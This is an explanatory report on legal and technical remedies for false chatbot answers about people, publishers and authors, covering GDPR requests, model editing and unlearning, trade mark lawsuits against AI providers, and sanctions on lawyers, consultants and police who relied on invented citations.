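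The request to the provider should quote the false statement, state what is true and attach any proof. It should ask separately for access, correction and erasure, because a provider that calls correction impossible still has to deal with the other two. The provider has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complicated requests. It may ask for proof of identity.

This step failed for Holmen, who got a form letter, and for Schrems, who got a refusal. Another problem is that providers' accounts of what they can do are hard to reconcile. In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and otherwise excluded the personal information from ChatGPT's answers. A few months later, it told Schrems that it could not correct his birth date. Both statements may be true if fine-tuning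 works only for some facts, but people requesting a correction can't tell whether it would work for theirs.

noyb argues that a company can keep records of its training data and so answer an access request with at least some idea of its sources. The company could search those records for a name, but a common name would return pages about many people, and the company can't give all those pages to one person. An access request is more likely to yield logs of the person's own chats, which don't explain where a false claim came from.

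The last step is a complaint to the data protection authority where the person lives or works, or where the breach happened. It costs nothing, and an organisation such as noyb can bring it on the person's behalf. The main problem is delay, especially once a complaint has moved to another country. Someone who hears nothing from the authority for three months can ask a court to make it act. The person can also sue the provider under the GDPR, including for compensation, which an authority can't award. If a false accusation is causing harm now, a court injunction of the kind the publishers obtained is likely to be much faster.

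### Whether the model contains the falsehood

A provider can stop a false answer from appearing without changing the model. Whether this is enough depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about that.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and stores numerical relationships among them, so the finished model holds no record of a person that anyone could look up. On this view, the rights to access, correction and erasure apply to what users type in and what the chatbot generates, but not to the model. A provider would comply by controlling the output, but would still need a legal basis for training on personal data.

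The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. The Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone using any means they are reasonably likely to use could extract the data of people in the training text or obtain it by asking questions. Many chatbots would have difficulty meeting this test because they readily give the birth dates of famous people.

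If a model contains personal data, filtering its answers hides an error without removing it. This is the position of noyb, which argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as well as to data it shares, and that OpenAI should not be able to "hide" false information while continuing to process it. On this view, Holmen would be entitled to a change in the model even though ChatGPT no longer calls him a murderer.

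The Board's test, whether training data can be recovered, fits some false answers better than others. Nobody has suggested that the training text contained a story about Holmen murdering his sons, and the model may have generated it while answering. When a model gives a different birthday each time, it is hard to identify a single stored date for the provider to correct. The test fits better when a model gives the same wrong date every time, because anyone can retrieve that date by asking and the provider knows what to correct. For a fabrication that appears only occasionally, Hamburg's focus on output seems more practical, as long as the provider has to prevent the next false answer and not just delete the last one.

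### Blocking a name

The simplest remedy is a filter that stops the chatbot whenever a certain name appears. It works immediately and needs no change to the model. But it also blocks every true statement about the person, which is why Turley complained of being deleted. People can often get around the filter by describing someone without using the name, and a filter in one app doesn't affect other products built on the same model.

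Blocking a name does the most harm when several people share it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer", which belongs to many people. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block. If one David Mayer had requested the block, it would have protected him but also stopped ChatGPT from naming all the others. A recruiter's chatbot might likewise refuse to summarise a job applicant's CV because someone with the same name had asked for a block, and the applicant would never learn why.

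A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with an accusation. That would leave a musician's biography intact, but it can also block true statements about someone with the same name. A filter on "MacIsaac" and "sexual assault" would have protected Ashley MacIsaac but suppressed accurate reports about the man Google's summary had confused him with. The public may have good reason to read those reports, and the GDPR's right to erasure makes an exception for freedom of expression and information. To tell the two men apart, a filter would need another detail, such as an occupation or a town, which users often leave out.

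### Overriding the answer with retrieved facts

Retrieval can replace a false answer without anyone having to find its origin. This worked for Holmen, whom ChatGPT stopped describing as a murderer after it began to search the web for people's names, as noyb acknowledges. Retrieval also keeps working when facts change, unlike a one-off correction.

The underlying model may still generate the old story when search is off or finds nothing useful. This is more likely to affect private people, because few web pages mention them. Newspapers covered Holmen's complaint, so there are now many pages about him, but most people would not want their name in the news next to the word "murderer" in order to correct a chatbot. Coverage can also backfire, as when Bing cited Turley's own column as a source for the accusation. A short, factual page on a personal or professional website is a safer source, though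 the system may not choose it.

### Editing and unlearning

Researchers have also tried to change the fact inside the model. In the best-known editing method, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, one layer of the model acts as a lookup table. It receives a key, a list of numbers that represents a subject such as a person's name, and returns a value that represents what the model associates with that subject. If W is the layer's matrix of weights (the numbers set in training), k is the person's key and v is a value that leads to the right answer, the edited matrix is:

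W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and including it keeps the change for other keys as small as possible. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the model now answers correctly about this person. Two people with the same name have nearly the same key unless the prompt distinguishes them, so an edit for one is likely to affect the other.

An edit can also leave related facts unchanged. If an edit changes someone's birth date, the model should also give a different age. Tests by Roi Cohen and colleagues in 2023 found that editing methods often failed to make such changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, which favours retrieval over editing for most corrections.

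Fabrications are harder to correct, because an edit needs a true fact to replace the false one. Schrems could supply his real birth date, but Holmen has no real conviction to replace the invented one for murder, and making a separate edit for every crime he did not commit is impossible. It would make more sense to have the model treat his name as unfamiliar and decline to answer. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this is possible in principle, though it too would affect everyone with the same name.

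Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training text, usually through further training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some of the authors. None of the methods they tested produced models close enough to ones that had never seen those authors to count as effective. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that compression can undo unlearning. Their unlearned models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% once the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, so the percentages may not carry over, but they are a reason to test for the falsehood again after unlearning. Unlearning also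 assumes that the falsehood came from training text, which isn't true of a pure fabrication.

### Retraining

The most thorough remedy is to delete the offending documents and retrain the model. noyb argues that this is currently the only way to be sure a false output is gone. Retraining a leading model for one person would cost far more than any authority is likely to consider a "reasonable step". Leaving the documents out of the next model is much cheaper, since providers release new models often.

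Retraining a model without a false source, such as a defamatory blog post, removes the error it learned from that source, provided that no copies remain in the training data. Retraining does not guarantee that the model won't fabricate claims about the person. Erasing true pages about them could make fabrication more likely, because base models err most on facts missing from their training text. It could also make the name so unfamiliar that the model abstains. Which happens probably depends on how well known the person was, and the only way to find out is to ask the new model. Someone who has already won a correction also needs to check the new model, because an edit to one model does not carry over to its successor unless the provider applies it again.

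## False attribution to publishers, brands and authors

Some false answers attribute invented statements to real publications. Eight American regional newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, sued Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2024. Their complaint describes one answer that falsely said the Tribune had recommended an infant lounger that the manufacturer had recalled after babies died, and another that falsely said the Denver Post had published evidence that smoking could cure asthma. The New York Times, which had sued four months earlier, objected to an answer that cited a nonexistent Times article from January 2020 linking orange juice to a type of cancer.

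Most of these newspapers' claims concern copyright, which protects an author's wording against copying. It doesn't cover an invented article, because the model has copied nothing. For invented articles, the publishers therefore rely on trade mark law, which protects the names customers use to identify where a product comes from. OpenAI's main defence to the copyright claims, made in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), is that its models supply facts, which nobody owns. That defence doesn't answer the complaint about a link between orange juice and cancer that the Times never reported, because the link is not a fact taken from the Times and the newspaper is objecting to the use of its name.

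### What a publisher must prove

The Lanham Act, the main American trade mark statute, lets publishers sue for infringement of a registered trade mark and for false designation of origin, which means misleading people about who is behind a product. Courts apply the same test to both claims, so a publisher may bring both. The publisher must own a valid mark and show that the defendant used it in commerce without consent, in a way likely to confuse consumers about where the defendant's goods come from or who sponsors them.

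Dilution means weakening a famous name, even if nobody is confused. The defendant must have used the name in commerce after it became famous, in a way likely to make it less distinctive (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment). The general public across the United States must widely recognise the name, which rules out most small brands and academic journals. The usual remedy is an injunction. To win money for tarnishment, the owner must also prove that the defendant wilfully intended to harm the name's reputation, which is difficult when no person chose the words.

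Trademark law developed around ordinary goods and doesn't fit invented articles well. ChatGPT users know that OpenAI runs it, unlike buyers of a counterfeit handbag, who think the company on the label made it. The comparison works best when a model writes a whole article under a newspaper's name, because the article is then something like a counterfeit of the newspaper's product. An answer containing only the false statement that the Times once linked orange juice to cancer doesn't imitate the newspaper's journalism. Dilution may suit that case better, or defamation if the statement is damaging enough.

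A third theory, misappropriation, has failed. The Times complained that chatbots exploited recommendations from Wirecutter, its product review site, and deprived it of commission by leaving out its links to shops. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed this claim in April 2025, partly because the answers named Wirecutter as their source (*Opinion*, 2025). Misappropriation of news requires a defendant to present someone else's work as its own, which is the opposite of false attribution.

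### The ruling against Cohere

The fullest ruling on false designation so far comes from a suit by 14 publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and The Guardian, against the Canadian AI company Cohere. In their copyright claims, the publishers allege that Cohere's model, Command, reproduced or closely paraphrased their articles when retrieval was on, and they supplied 75 examples. In their trade mark claims, they allege that when retrieval was off, Command often made up the text of an article that a user requested and attributed it to the publisher.

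Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trade mark claims, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025 (McMahon, 2025, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*). Cohere had argued that it did not use the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to the model rather than for particular answers, and each answer goes to a single user. McMahon replied that the names appeared in a free online trial meant to attract paying customers. That reasoning may not apply to a business that runs the model privately for its own staff. The Berlin court that ruled on perfume brands applied different law and took a narrower view of what counts as use.

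Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified any confused customers. New York's federal courts usually assess confusion by weighing eight factors, such as the strength of the mark and the sophistication of buyers. McMahon considered this unnecessary because the names in Cohere's outputs were identical to the publishers' marks. She also found confusion plausible because the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. A reader who knew of those deals could easily assume that Cohere had one too.

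Cohere also argued that it used the names only to identify the articles users had requested. American law allows this kind of reference, called nominative fair use, if it does not imply a false connection with the name's owner. The publishers answered that the same logic would let anyone use Chanel's name to identify handbags that Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed but left the final decision on this defence for later.

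The hardest objection comes from *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court case about a company that repackaged an old television series as its own. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or words in them. McMahon read the case as covering only defendants who present another's work as their own. Cohere had allegedly done the reverse, presenting its own text as the publishers' work. The distinction makes sense because only the second practice uses a publisher's reputation to make the text credible. But Cohere could argue on appeal that the Supreme Court's definition excludes both kinds of authorship dispute.

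The law firm Thompson Coburn considers the trade mark ruling the most novel part of the decision (*Cited and Indicted*, 2025). However, the court was only ruling on a motion to dismiss.

### How famous a name must be

The main dispute about dilution so far has been over fame. OpenAI argued that the names of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News and The Denver Post were not famous enough. Stein disagreed in the April 2025 opinion, finding it enough at that stage that the papers had described more than a century of publication, circulation in all 50 states and 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them.

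Ziff Davis, which owns websites such as CNET and PCMag, did less well. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, allowed only part of its dilution claim against OpenAI to continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he dismissed the part covering names that Ziff Davis had not adequately shown to be famous. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reads the same decision as allowing a dilution claim based on generated text that contains none of the owner's content, which is more encouraging for publishers.

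A local newspaper may have a stronger claim under New York's dilution law, which requires a distinctive name but not a famous one. The Daily News papers also rely on it, and Stein rejected Microsoft's argument that the law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

Trade mark dilution is easy to confuse with "market dilution", a copyright argument in the same litigation. The market dilution argument is that cheap generated articles, whatever name they carry, compete with real ones. The publishers estimate that a million such articles would cost about $6,800 to generate, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

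### Where the cases stand

No court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, whether an invented article infringes or dilutes a publisher's trade mark. The table separates claims over invented text from claims over copying.

| Case | Claim over invented text | Progress of that claim | Copyright claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI | Dilution | Defendants did not seek early dismissal | Summary judgment motions pending |
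| Daily News papers v. Microsoft and OpenAI | Dilution, under federal and New York law | Survived motions to dismiss, April 2025 | Summary judgment motions pending |
| Dow Jones v. Perplexity | False designation and dilution | In discovery, no ruling on its merits | In discovery |
| Britannica v. Perplexity | False designation | No known ruling on its merits | Perplexity sought to dismiss the claim over its answers, November 2025 |
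| Fourteen publishers v. Cohere | Trade mark infringement and false designation | Survived a motion to dismiss, November 2025; in discovery | Survived the same motion; in discovery |

In the first two cases, all sides asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's motion covers training, web browsing and the removal of copyright notices, but not dilution, so winning it would not settle whether invented articles harm the newspapers' names. Microsoft wants judgment on every claim against it. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Times has dropped its claim that OpenAI contributed to copyright infringement by users, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

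Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the owner of the New York Post are suing the AI search company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes two copyright claims, one for copying articles into Perplexity's database and one for reproducing them in answers, and a third for attributing "made-up text" to the newspapers. In August 2025 the court decided only that the case could proceed in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025). In April 2026 the judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs, Moreno (2026) reports in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*. Those logs may show how often real users received invented text under a newspaper's name, which the publishers in the Cohere case had not shown when McMahon ruled.

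The encyclopaedia publisher Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster jointly sued Perplexity (Britannica, 2025). They point out in their complaint that Perplexity advertised with the phrase "Skip the links", which makes it harder to argue that users would check an attribution. The two companies brought a similar suit against OpenAI in March 2026. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains that the OpenAI suit covers undisclosed omissions as well as hallucinations. An answer that leaves out part of an encyclopaedia entry without saying so can mislead readers about what Britannica published, even if all the remaining text is genuine.

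### Prompts, surveys and disclaimers

Perplexity has blamed its users in two other lawsuits, brought by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. It argues that copyright infringement in its answers results from "highly atypical" prompts written for litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). A similar defense would be partly persuasive in the orange juice example, because the prompt asked for an essay about newspapers' reporting of a link to cancer and so assumed that such reporting existed. The defense would be weak if a user asked for a genuine article and received an invented one.

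If these cases reach trial, the publishers will need better evidence of confusion than an identical name. Trade mark owners often commission surveys to provide it. Researchers could show one group an invented article with the newspaper's name and another group the same text without it, then ask both who they think published it. If 45% of the first group and 10% of the second named the newspaper, the name would account for 35 percentage points of the confusion. The survey would have to use the chatbot's real layout, including any warnings.

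Providers can point to those warnings, but a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does not tell readers that the newspaper never wrote the article. Many would take it to mean the newspaper's article might contain errors. American courts are also wary of relying on disclaimers to prevent confusion. In a 1987 dispute between the television channels HBO and Showtime, the federal appeals court in New York put a heavy burden on the infringer to prove that its disclaimers would significantly reduce confusion.

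Accurate attribution can help OpenAI in the copyright dispute, in which publishers accuse it of removing information that identifies their work. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert responded that users would have recognised the source in 63 of 68 alleged reproductions. But when a model invents an article, clear attribution makes the harm worse.

### Individual authors

Few authors have names that work as trade marks. Stephen King did, and in 1992 the same appeals court upheld an order against advertising a film as "Stephen King's *The Lawnmower Man*" when he had no part in making it. A scholar whose name appears on an invented paper would usually struggle to show a comparable commercial interest. In Oetken (2025), *Opinion and Order*, two voice actors who sued over AI clones of their voices lost their Lanham Act claims but could continue under a New York law against using a person's name,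 picture or voice for advertising or trade without consent. That law does not obviously cover a name in a chatbot's list of references either.

Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand have a more suitable rule, the right not to be named as the author of something one did not write. It is one of the moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection with a work. The British version covers people who have never published anything, and it does not require fame or damage to reputation. Alan Clark, a politician known for his diaries, used it in 1998 against the Evening Standard, a London newspaper that had published spoof diaries under his name. Each column also named the journalist who had written it, but the High Court found this too weak to correct the false impression. A small notice under a chatbot's answer might fail for the same reason.

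The British right against false attribution applies only to a "work", which probably includes an invented article but not an invented title. The defendant must also have issued the work or communicated it to the public, and one answer in a private chat may not qualify. For online communication, the claimant must show that the provider knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false, so an author should notify the provider before suing. No court appears to have applied the right to a chatbot.

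The United States has a similar right only for visual art such as paintings and sculptures. In Germany, the general right of personality protects people from having invented words attributed to them. In 1973 the country's Constitutional Court upheld compensation for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over a magazine's invented interview with her. An author in Germany could seek an injunction without proving fault, as the Munich publishers did.

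For most academics, a lawsuit over an invented paper would not be worth the cost, and the urgent task is to stop the reference spreading. The first step is to search for the title in Google Scholar, which can list a work only because other papers cite it. If a published paper cites the invented one, its editor can correct the reference. Later authors may copy the reference from that paper, so correcting it there is more useful than getting a promise from the chatbot's provider. The academic should also delete the entry from any author profile that added it automatically.

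An academic credited with an invented paper can post a complete list of publications on their university page, so readers can see that the paper is missing. It is better not to repeat the false title there, since a search system may cite the page as evidence that the paper exists. In Europe, the academic can also ask the model's provider to correct or erase the attribution as inaccurate personal data. A defamation claim is worth considering only if the paper would discredit its supposed author, for example by defending faked results.

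## Duties of people and organisations that use generated answers

An invented reference usually does little harm until somebody copies it into a document that others rely on. The person who copied it is often easier to hold responsible than the model's provider. Lawyers, companies, consultants, police forces and journalists already had duties to check what they passed on, and courts and regulators have applied those duties to generated text with few changes.

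### Court filings

In American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their case. The best-known breach involving AI is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers' research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT for help and then cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

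On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The penalty was for failing to check the opinions and also for acting in bad faith after they were challenged. Castel also made the lawyers write to their client, Mata, and to each judge named on an invented opinion. Those judges were third parties, like scholars credited with papers they never wrote. Mata lost his case the same day because he had sued too late.

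Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. It also includes a few rulings in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out false citations unrelated to AI, and it cannot include errors that nobody noticed. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

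In May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counted 116 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings, from 12 countries. The total reached about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,545 by early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 23 November it was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

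The pace may be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". The quarterly figures total 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over the same period. More than 200 of the new entries therefore seem to be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the recent quarters will probably gain late entries too.

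Most people caught relying on false generated answers in court have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for self-represented people in the United States by October 2026 and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% of his entries as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, though he includes suspected and disputed cases.

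Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers were involved in such filings. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms dominate the American profession, so these figures don't prove their lawyers are more careless. Large organisations make the same mistake. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court in 2026, apparently after reading an AI response to an internet search.

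### Penalties and costs to other people

A lawyer's response when someone spots an error can matter as much as the error itself. The table shows five American cases. Vaquill summarised four of them, and the fifth, *Leiske v. Kidd*, comes from *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Case | Conduct after the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
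| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims they had supported | $110,204, the largest sum in Vaquill's count |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
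| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, 2026 | Removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false account of the cases | $2,500 |

Sums above $100,000 are rare. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Some of these sums reimburse opponents rather than punish the lawyer. In another 2026 case, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in reimbursement to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Those lawyers had already tried to collect the money directly but got what the judge called the "runaround".

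Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. The New York judge also ended the case as a sanction. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs any further. The false material in the New Mexico murder appeal included invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, so a man trying to overturn his conviction was relying on a lawyer who had not read the record properly.

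False answers take up time that judges could have spent on the merits of a dispute, and judges can also repeat the errors in their rulings. In 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings containing errors from their staff's use of AI. A mistake in a ruling is worse than one in a lawyer's brief because later courts may rely on the ruling.

### New court rules

Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered but rejected a rule requiring everyone to certify how they had used AI. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from the firm it punished in *Lnu*. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one southern state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers must check AI research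 against authoritative sources, and that serious breaches could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

For American lawyers, a certificate mostly repeats what Rule 11 requires. It may help self-represented people more, since they sign under the same rule but have probably never read it. If the court asked them on the form whether they had opened each case, they would at least learn that a chatbot's list of cases is not enough.

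### Company chatbots

A company that gives customers false information can be liable for negligent misrepresentation. In Canada, the customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Jake Moffatt proved all five against Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read it.

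In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not. The Munich court later took a similar view of the links in Google's AI Overviews.

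The case is famous but has limited value as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the system may not have been a language model. That hardly affects the reasoning, which depends on whose website gave the answer. The decision compensated only Moffatt, and anyone else given the same answer would have had to bring a separate claim.

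No appeal court appears to have ruled on negligent misrepresentation by a company's chatbot. Later rulings have relied on other law. The clinic in Hamm lost under unfair competition rules, which did not require a patient to have lost money. The Chinese provider that avoided liability for a false answer about a university had a harder task than Air Canada, which only had to state its own refund policy correctly. A company will find it hard to defend a careless answer about its own prices or terms, because it has the correct information.

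### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A consultant's duty comes mainly from its contract. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. The next month, some of its references were found not to exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. VT News' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* credits the discovery to Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who flagged more than a dozen false references. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

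In a letter to DEWR on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22%, according to finance department evidence quoted in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A corrected version of the report disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That version also needed correcting, and DEWR replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

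The references mattered because the department had paid for an independent assurance review, and readers of such a review need to know what its claims are based on. A genuine reference added after publication may support a claim but can't have been its original basis. A partial refund might be fair if the invented references were unimportant and the analysis of the computer system was sound.

The government did not catch the errors either. The finance department told senators it had learned of them from the media. Jobseekers had the most at stake, because they needed a reliable review of a system that could penalise them. The false references also misled readers about the work of the academics and the judge they named.

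### West Midlands Police and the invented match

Police should validate intelligence before advising others to act on it. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided, as West Midlands Police had recommended, that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. In a written report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October, the force cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. An interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

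The invented match could not have persuaded the group to impose the ban, because it appeared in the report eight days after the ban. But the group intended to use that report to reconsider the issue from scratch, and the ban stayed in place. Other AI-generated material may have influenced the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), an official report by members of parliament, found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at a match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

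The letter included the claim that people had been "thrown into the river", which the later report attributed to Maccabi fans. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The public evidence does not show whether Copilot, an officer or both reversed the roles. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, blamed confirmation bias for the wider pattern of exaggeration. Officers who already thought the fans were dangerous had little reason to question a search result that supported that view.

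The force then gave parliament false information about the error. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing days later. The committee found that the use of Copilot had been unauthorised, that nobody had told Guildford about it before he gave evidence in January, and that he had not intentionally misled it. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

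Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* says instead that Cooke found Guildford himself had used AI to compile inaccurate intelligence. Cooke's letter does not say that. The mistake shows how easily people, too, can attach a real event to the wrong person.

The Home Secretary declared that she had no confidence in Guildford, the first such declaration in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He has since left the post. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for lesser misconduct. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

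The force's exaggerations damaged the reputation of Maccabi's supporters, who had no part in the decision. The committee also found that the failure to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before the ban had seriously damaged relations with it, but found no evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision.

In another English case, an officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to influence the sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Even if every fact in such a statement is right, the court may mistake the model's words for the mother's.

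### Journalism and repeated accusations

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer had used AI for the list and had not checked the results. The syndication company King Features supplied the list in a supplement, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the supplement. Each organisation could have assumed that somebody earlier in the chain had checked the list.

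Publishing a chatbot's false claim that someone committed a crime could lead to a libel claim. Under the ordinary rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is responsible for it as if they had made it themselves, and adding "according to ChatGPT" does not help much. In England, a newspaper that relies on truth as its defence must prove that the person committed the crime, not just that a chatbot said so. In the United States, the claimant usually also has to prove fault, but publishing a chatbot's accusation without checking it would be good evidence of negligence.

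American newspapers have some protection when they reprint stories from a reputable news agency without reason to doubt them. A publisher who repeats a chatbot's answer has a weaker claim to that protection if the chatbot warns users about its mistakes. Fred Riehl, the journalist who received the false accusation against Mark Walters, avoided the problem by checking the accusation and not publishing it.

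Section 230 might provide an exception online, but it would not protect a printed newspaper. It protects users of internet services as well as the companies that run them, and in 2006 California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A person who posts a chatbot's accusation could argue that they are protected because the chatbot's provider created it. No court appears to have accepted this argument for generated text, and it would be weaker if the person had prompted the accusation.

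### Why warnings have not stopped the errors

After *Mata*, Willison expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called this naive. Lee expected better technology to have solved the problem by now, but it has not.

Workload is part of the explanation. Pfefferkorn points to busy caseloads, health problems and caring responsibilities, which are especially hard to manage in a firm with one or two lawyers. These pressures make people want a faster way to write a brief and leave them less time to check it. This evidence comes largely from lawyers explaining themselves after being caught, so it may overstate how much was beyond their control.

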